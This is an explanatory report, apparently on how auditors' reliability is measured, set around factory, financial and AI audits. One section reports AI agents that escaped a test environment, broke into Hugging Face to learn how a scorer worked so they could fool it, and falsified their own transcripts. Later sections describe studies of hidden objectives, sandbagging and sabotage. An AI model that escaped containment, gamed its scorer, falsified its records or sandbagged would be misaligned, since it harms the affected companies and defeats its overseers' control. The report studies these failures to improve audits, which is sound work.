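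Like RINA's auditors, an auditor sent by KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, missed the danger. In a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says this auditor visited four times, until "no fire safety findings were left", the last time in December 2011. The factory may have become safe and then got worse, but the repeated visits would also have taught its managers what auditors wanted to see.

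This was very probably an audit failure. Fire safety was in scope, and an unannounced visit or a few conversations with workers away from the factory could have revealed that extinguishers were being brought in and taken away. Some of the evidence comes from survivors and campaigners seeking redress, so it deserves a little caution, but RINA had at least as much reason to defend its certificate.

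The certificate itself may also have done harm. KiK cited it as a reason for having placed orders in good faith. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* reports the argument that once the factory was certified, neither KiK nor the owners had any incentive to make it safer. A *New York Times* article archived by News Sniffer reports that the owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence after the fire.

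### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own investigation, as summarised by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activity leading up to the break-in begins |
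| July 8 | The main part of the incident begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

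The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the victim, had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the break-in. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar break-ins.

No outside evaluator had given OpenAI's test environment a clean audit. The closest earlier work was METR's assessment of OpenAI and three other developers, which ended in mid-March. METR had warned about small rogue deployments and found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Apollo Research had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for catastrophic scheming. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,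 reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI said it was a research model it did not intend to release, so pre-release tests would not normally have included it.

This was not an audit failure by the definition above, because the activity began in May, after METR's assessment period had ended, and was outside the scope of pre-release tests. METR's spring report holds up quite well, because it warned about the general kind of behaviour that followed. But no one had the job of checking whether OpenAI's test environments could contain its agents, and whether its monitors would detect an escape.

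### What the investigators were shown

OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research alongside two of its own staff. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a much broader set. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they had spoken with nine researchers. They estimate that this covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board between July 7 and 13.

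They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on this board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They feared that the automated scorer would check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. (OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they feared.)

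The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful experiments of this kind. The investigators found no falsification on a larger scale, but could not rule it out. This is a problem for auditors of AI agents, because transcripts are usually the main evidence of what the agents did.

The three investigators had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them.

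### Why critics disputed the investigation's independence

Some readers objected that nobody would call such an investigation independent in another industry. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, and could redact the report or decline to invite METR next time. The critics wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of plane crash investigators, with full access and control over what they publish.

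METR's own report gives them some support. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

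Some facts count in the investigation's favor. METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and METR reported that, except where noted, the company had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also twice gave the investigators more than it had first agreed to, which suggests it was not trying to learn and reveal as little as possible.

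The critics' strongest point is that the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or how the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The public therefore has a fairly credible outside account of what the agents did and why. It has only OpenAI's account of why the company took a week to notice, and that question matters more for deciding how far to trust OpenAI's controls.

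### How hidden fraud comes to light

Routine audits uncovered none of these three failures. These cases are notorious and may not be typical, but larger collections of fraud cases show much the same pattern.

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about frauds they had investigated in which people cheated their own employers. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors uncovered 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External auditors were the first to find only about 2%.

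External auditors had audited the accounts of 83% of the victims, so a lack of audits doesn't explain the low figure. Even if all the auditors' discoveries were among those victims, they would have been first to find only about 2.4% of the frauds detected there (2% / 0.83).

This doesn't mean that an external auditor has a 2% chance of finding a fraud, because a tip may arrive before the yearly audit. Financial auditors also look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and most of these frauds were thefts with a median loss of around $100,000, which a large company's auditor could properly ignore. The frauds that external auditors found first had a median loss more than twice that of frauds found through tips. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

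Audits may also help in ways that the 2% figure doesn't measure. Victims with external audits had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without. The difference was larger for surprise audits. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations that used them and 16 months in those that didn't. Better-run organisations probably use more controls of every kind, so audits are probably not the only cause of these differences. Still, the result for surprise audits fits the story of the extinguishers in Karachi.

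Large corporate frauds come to light in a similar way. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended less on investors, auditors and the securities regulator than on employees, journalists and industry regulators. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both made people more likely to blow the whistle.

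This suggests that staff at AI companies should have a safe way to talk to outside auditors. An auditor who may speak only to employees approved by the company loses much of the information that staff could provide.

### How much fraud nobody finds

The same three economists estimated the number of undetected frauds in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. All of them had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the accounts they inherited closely. Journalists also searched these companies for similar frauds, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

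Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and s the chance that it comes to light under this extra scrutiny. If Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, then

share of other companies with a revealed fraud = f × d

share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud = f × s

Let f be the share of companies that commit fraud, d the share of frauds that come to light in normal times, and s the share that come to light under extra scrutiny. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies (f × d) by the rate at former Andersen clients (f × s) cancels f, which nobody can observe, and leaves d/s. If frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, d/s would be one third. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud, s would be 1, and only a third of frauds would come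 to light in normal times.

Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the later scrutiny could not have deterred them. Their best estimate of d, the share of frauds normally detected, was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Broader measures of misconduct gave estimates of about 50%. They also estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

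The 33% estimate of d, the share of frauds detected in normal times, assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely too optimistic. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds, d would fall to about 26%. Other companies also came under somewhat closer scrutiny after Enron, so the true d in normal times is probably lower than the estimate for that reason too.

The method could instead exaggerate how much fraud goes undetected elsewhere if the assumption about Andersen's clients is wrong and they were unusually fraudulent. More frauds would then have surfaced among them for that reason alone. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. That is good evidence, although some of the measures count only frauds that somebody caught. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies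 nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

The 33% is the chance that anyone exposes a fraud, so the chance that the auditor does must be lower. The figure can't be applied directly to AI, where nobody has a comparable estimate, but it is a reason not to treat a few years without an exposed failure as proof that a company's audits are working.

### The audits that leave no story

Famous failures are just as poor a guide to how well audits work, because people rarely hear about the harm that audits prevent. If an auditor finds a blocked exit and the factory clears it, nobody writes about any injuries this prevents. Similarly, the women Brackwell's tool would have rejected for warehouse jobs won't know that an audit helped them if it leads the company to withdraw the tool for those jobs.

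Suppose 1,000 factories have blocked exits, and 2% of those that don't clear them will have a deadly fire within ten years. Suppose also that every factory is audited and that those with an adverse finding clear their exits.

| Blocked exits that auditors find | Factories still dangerous | Deadly fires | Fires that follow a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 900 | 18 | 18 |
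| 90% | 100 | 2 | 2 |

Every deadly fire follows a clean audit, whether the auditors are excellent or useless, so a journalist who investigated each fire would find the same damning story in both cases. Only the number of fires would differ, and interpreting that number requires knowing how many fires to expect without audits.

A case like Ali Enterprises can therefore show how an audit goes wrong, which helps people design later audits, but it can't show how often audits go wrong. Finding that out requires examining ordinary audits as well as notorious ones, as regulators do when they inspect audit firms.

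## How an auditor's reliability is measured

An auditor's reliability consists of two probabilities. Sensitivity is the chance that the auditor detects a serious fault that is present, and the false alarm rate is the chance that the auditor reports one where there is none. An auditor's ordinary results don't show these probabilities, because usually nobody knows which of the audited systems were faulty.

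Suppose an auditor examines 100 hiring tools and reports a serious fault in 10 of them. The share it reports depends on three things:

share reported faulty = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

The base rate is the share of tools that really have a fault. Only the left side of the equation is known, so auditors with very different reliability could have produced the same 10 reports.

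| The 100 tools | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 are faulty and the auditor finds them all | 100% | 0% |
| 40 are faulty and the auditor finds 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 are faulty, and the auditor finds 1 and wrongly accuses 9 sound tools | 10% | 10% |
| None is faulty | Unknown | 10% |

The auditor in the third row does no better than someone who picks 10 tools at random. Telling these cases apart requires the right answer, or at least a second answer, from another source. Researchers can plant the faults themselves or wait to see which systems fail, another team can repeat the audit, or an inspector can read the auditor's files.

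### Planted faults

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed such games as a test of AI audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective, a form of "reward hacking", which means pursuing a high score in training instead of the quality the score is supposed to measure. They then trained the model to keep this objective secret. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the objective. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

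People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run it with hundreds of teams. AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a study from July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of realistic attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal workings and for searching its training data by meaning were key to success. The researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the 42% figure may overstate its ability.

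AuditBench tested 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four versions of an open model, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of discouraging confessions. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a second AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

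With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best extra tool, a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. One tool meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22%, partly because the target then reported faults it didn't have. Tools that examine the target's internals helped with some targets, but never as much as the best tools that don't examine internals.

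An effective tool didn't always make the auditor more effective. When the researchers offered the investigator a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, in two thirds of runs the investigator never used it. In other cases it saw good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to a particular auditor using particular tools, and a company can't claim the same figure just by buying the same software.

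The scoring was also generous, because an investigator that made ten guesses counted as successful if only one was right. A real auditor who reported ten faults in a company would soon lose clients if nine of them didn't exist.

### What three successes in four can show

Three successes out of four sounds like a sensitivity of 75%, but four trials are compatible with a very wide range of values. Treat the four teams as independent trials with the same sensitivity, p. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

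4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The result is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 19% to 99%. If 75 of 100 teams had succeeded, the interval would run from 65% to 83%.

Measuring an auditor's reliability takes a range of faults as well as repeated attempts. The four teams all examined the same model, so even 100 teams would have measured only how easy its fault is to find. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but only 14 behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator found one behaviour, withholding information when a user might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, scepticism about AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs on one set of models. The average of 35.5% therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose.

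### Games that include sound models

None of these games measured a false alarm rate, since every model had a planted fault and auditors lost nothing by being suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners did measure one in a game about "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. An auditor who can't detect sandbagging may declare a dangerous model harmless.

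In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not underperform, although the red team had given some of them odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. A blue team of three or four people had to determine which models were underperforming. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

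In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three sound models. It said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. Only one of its five verdicts was correct. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the first sandbagger, and it still accused two of the sound models.

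The training method worked much better than these scores suggest. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but the team ran out of time to try it everywhere. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't detect it. This is sensible when the auditor only wants to know how capable a model is, but it doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

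Anthropic's own auditors did much better against models that were easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on two sound models and three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not trained to hide it. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to reach a verdict. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

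On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they didn't stand out in its averages or summary because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Although neither was hiding, an auditor who read only a summary of the automated search could easily have missed them.

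| Game | Faulty models caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Sound models accused | 95% interval for false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, first phase | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| Sandbagging, second phase | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Overt saboteurs, person with agent | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |

These intervals are almost useless as estimates, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their game can't provide detection rates. The games are more useful for showing how audits go wrong. They also suggest that catching careless saboteurs may be little evidence that an audit would catch careful ones.

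Asking a model whether it is sandbagging also produces false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that when researchers put 11 such questions to ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 6.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Sensitivity measured on planted faults is a good guide to real audits only if natural faults are about as hard to find. If natural faults are harder to find, the measurement overstates the auditor's sensitivity in real audits, and if they are easier, it understates it.

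If planted faults are easier to find, the games overstate sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Models that underperform because of a planted trigger may also be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons that were not planted. Auditors in a game also know that they are looking for a planted fault, whereas in real audits most systems may be fine, and auditors have to stay alert without that encouragement.

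If planted faults are harder to find than natural ones, the games understate auditors' sensitivity. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to beat the auditors, which resembles a dishonest developer more than an accident. A model that had started to underperform by itself might discuss its plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. The red team's models could underperform without such reasoning because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly.

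The games probably underestimate how well auditors find accidental faults that nobody has tried to hide, but because today's planted faults are fairly simple, they probably overestimate how well auditors find faults that a capable model conceals. The training method alone made a large difference in AuditBench, where the average success rate across tools ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so an auditor should report results for several kinds of planted fault as well as the average.

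Researchers can also plant only the faults they think of, so an auditing game can't measure how well an auditor detects other kinds of failure. This bias always makes the auditor look better than it is.

The problem is much smaller for Brackwell's hiring tool. A tester could make 40 copies of it and alter 20 so that they score women slightly lower for one type of job. Natural bias would look much the same in the results, so the share of altered copies that an auditor caught would be a decent estimate of the auditor's sensitivity. The share of unaltered copies that the auditor flagged as biased would give its false alarm rate.

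### Repeat audits

A second audit needs no planted fault. It also tests the auditor on real faults, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat did. When both audits produce a list of faults, the overlap gives an estimate of what each one missed. Say that one team finds 12 faults in Brackwell's tool and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 faults, so

estimated sensitivity of the first team = 6 / 10 = 60%

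estimated total number of faults = 12 / 0.60 = 20

The two teams together found 16 different faults and have probably missed about 4 more. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark some, release them and count how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated and that all the faults they report are real. If the tool has another 20 faults that neither team's methods could reveal, the overlap stays the same, but the first team's true sensitivity is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimated sensitivity too high for both teams.

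Even competent teams can get different scores on the same simple test. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on a set of school mathematics problems were 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%. After sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

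On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the American team had spent more effort on its instructions to the model. Its score was closer to what the model can do with help, so the teams had measured slightly different things and no one had made a mistake. A repeat audit can show that two results differ, but people still have to work out whether either is wrong.

### Inspecting the auditor's files

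A cheaper check is to read the first auditor's working papers and assess whether the evidence in them supports the conclusion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, does this every year for the largest firms. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* says inspectors choose completed audits without letting the firm influence the choice, then read the papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the team. If they suspect a deficiency, they notify the firm in writing and consider its reply before deciding whether to report the deficiency.

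The most serious kind of deficiency means that the firm didn't have enough suitable evidence for its opinion when it issued that opinion. The latest results came out in August 2026 and cover inspections carried out in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these shares of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
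|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, puts the 2025 average for all six at 13% of 312 audits.

A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. If Brackwell's auditor had copied the selection rates from Brackwell's website without checking them, the audit would be deficient even if the rates were correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors found 18 deficient EY audits in 2024, and that only one company corrected its accounts in connection with those inspections. More of the 18 sets of accounts may have been wrong, but inspectors often can't tell because they see only what the auditor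 kept and what the company published.

The rates also don't describe all of a firm's audits. The inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits in 2025, choosing 48 for signs of risk, 12 at random and 4 for a special project. All three deficient audits were among the 48. The random ones are the better guide to EY's ordinary work, but finding no deficiencies in 12 audits is still compatible with a true deficiency rate of about 22%. The inspectors also read only parts of each file. The PCAOB warns that its selections aren't a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

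A deficiency rate measures whether auditors did the work that the standards require, so it is neither a sensitivity nor a false alarm rate. An audit firm could do all of that work and still miss most frauds if a careful fraudster can pass the required tests.

An auditor's measured reliability also depends on the inspector. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce a fall like the one from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times. Earlier trends pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the board may have removed some findings after firms objected, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. EY attributes the improvement to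 a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Both explanations may be partly right. Rates were already falling before the board changed, and according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the four largest firms had a combined rate of only 12% in 2020, so 8% is conceivable. The published figures can't show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient. To test this, current inspectors could re-examine some files from 2023 without seeing the original findings. If they reported far fewer deficiencies, the standard of inspection would have changed.

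Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. Its inspectors would find it harder to decide what counts as a sufficient audit file, because there is no settled standard yet for how much testing is enough to support a claim that a model is safe.

### Waiting for later events

Later events are the most convincing test of an audit because they involve real faults in real systems. But they can take a long time to happen, and the record of them is biased.

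The faults an auditor misses often stay hidden, which can make the auditor look more reliable than it is. Suppose an auditor correctly reports faults at 6 companies, and 3 companies it cleared turn out years later to have had a fault at the time. The auditor would appear to have found 6 of 9 faulty companies, or 67%. But if only a third of hidden faults come to light, which is roughly what Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the auditor missed 9 faulty companies and found only 6 of 15, or 40%.

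A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the company fixes the fault before it causes harm. To count such warnings correctly, someone would have to record whether the fault existed before the fix.

Comparing an auditor's judgments with later events hardly works for catastrophic risk. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but wasn't confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. Another year without a catastrophe wouldn't show that METR was right, because even if the risk were 5% a year, most years would pass without one. The models would also be out of date by the time enough years had passed to test the auditor's judgment.

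### Agreement between AI auditors

AI agents now do much of the reading in audits of AI, and running a second one is cheap. It is tempting to treat agreement between them as proof that both are right. But two auditors who rarely report anything will agree most of the time by chance. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of AI models as auditors of computer-using agents, corrects for this with a standard measure called Cohen's kappa:

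κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two auditors each flag 5 of the same 100 systems, but only one system is on both lists. They agree on 92 systems, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither did. By chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16.

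A high kappa doesn't prove accuracy either, since auditors can share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

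effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of similar ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

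These were general language questions, many of them ambiguous enough that people disagree on the answers, and most of the models are now old. The exact figures may not apply to audits, but the underlying problem probably does, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an old finding that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, even if they share no code. It proposes grading an audit partly on how closely the auditor's underlying model is related to the one it examines.

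AI judges look less reliable when compared with people than when compared with one another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by government institutes in which two AI judges and human raters decided whether AI agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and private information. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human raters in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they sometimes passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human raters could see the AI verdicts, which may have made them agree with the AI judges more often, and they sometimes disagreed among themselves.

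When the right answers are known, low agreement between two auditors can show that they catch different errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in astrophysics papers. The detections of two leading systems had a correlation of only 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers, where each system was the best at one kind, the correlation was about 0.04. Using both systems would therefore catch noticeably more errors than using either alone. Without the planted errors, an outsider would have seen only that the two systems often disagreed, and might have concluded that neither was reliable.

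## Base rates: what a clean or adverse result should lead a reader to believe

To interpret an audit report, a reader needs to know the base rate of serious faults as well as the auditor's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The same adverse finding can mean that a system is probably faulty if serious faults are common, or probably fine if they are rare.

### Bayes' rule in counts

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 AI systems, 10 of which have a serious fault, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, they catch 6 of the faulty systems, miss 4, and wrongly flag 49.5 of the 990 sound ones.

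| | Adverse result | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No serious fault | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All systems | 55.5 | 944.5 | 1,000 |

Each column gives the probability of a fault after that result:

after a clean result: 4 / 944.5 ≈ 0.4%

after an adverse result: 6 / 55.5 ≈ 11%

If 1% of systems are faulty and auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, an adverse result raises the probability that a system is faulty from 1% to at most about 17%. Out of every 100 systems, the auditors would flag about five of the 99 sound ones and at most one faulty one. Many people would expect the probability to rise to 95%, because the auditors are wrong about only 5% of sound systems.

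With base rate b, sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, the same calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(fault after a clean result) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

P(fault after an adverse result) = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

If sensitivity is only 10%, the auditors catch 1 faulty system and miss 9. A clean result then lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to 0.95% (9 / 949.5), and an adverse result raises it from 1% to only 2%, so a reader learns almost nothing from either. If sensitivity fell to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, neither result would change the probability of a fault.

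A clean result from the same auditor can be strong evidence against one fault and weak evidence against another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical test for sandbagging, with a threshold set to flag 10% of models that are not sandbagging. In one setting, it flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. If 1% of models sandbagged in each way, a clean result would lower the probability of targeted sandbagging to about 0.1%, but the probability of uniform sandbagging only to 0.9%. The trials are few, but the gap is wide enough that "no sandbagging found" would be a misleading summary.

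A high pass rate is not a reason for trust either. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 5 claims at random in a document with 40, of which 2 are false. The auditor misses both false claims with probability (35/40) × (34/39), or 76%. If half of all 40-claim documents are entirely correct and the other half have 2 false claims, 88% will pass, but a document that passes has only a 57% chance of being entirely correct.

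### Following up an adverse result

An 11% chance of a serious fault is too low to declare a system faulty but high enough to delay its release for a closer look. Suppose a second, more accurate test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Among the 55.5 systems with adverse results, it flags 5.4 of the 6 faulty systems and about 0.5 of the 49.5 sound ones. A system that fails both tests therefore has a probability of 5.4 / 5.9, or about 92%, of being faulty.

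Only 56 systems need the exact test instead of all 1,000, so the test can be expensive. Anthropic's September search of its records used the same approach. Fewer than one in a million of the transcripts flagged by its initial scan belonged to a break-in. That rate would be far too low for a final verdict, but it was acceptable for a scan whose output another reader would check.

The second test should not share the first test's errors. In the sandbagging game, a second test that also reacted to the sound models' odd habits would have confirmed the false accusations. Retesting only the flagged systems would also miss the 4 faulty systems that got a clean result. Retesting 100 of the cleared systems at random would have only about a 36% chance of including any of them.

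### Repeated clean audits

If one clean audit lowers the probability of a fault to 0.4%, several in a row will lower it much further only if the auditors' misses are unrelated.

Suppose instead that 3 of the 10 faulty systems have a kind of fault that no auditor's methods can reveal, and that each auditor has a 6/7 chance of catching each of the other 7. Each auditor's sensitivity is still 60%. To keep the numbers simple, assume that follow-up tests clear all the sound systems.

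| Clean audits in a row | Probability of a fault if misses are unrelated | Probability of a fault with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.30% |

With the blind spot, nearly all the reassurance comes from the first audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the general formula. If auditors share a blind spot that hides a fault with probability γ, and otherwise each misses it independently with probability q, then

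chance that k auditors all miss the fault = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Adding auditors shrinks only the second term, so one auditor with a different blind spot can be more useful than any number of similar ones.

AI auditors share blind spots, although nobody has measured γ for real audits. In Kohli's panel of nine models, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, found that 21 configurations of AI judges carried about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from another developer helps but is not fully independent.

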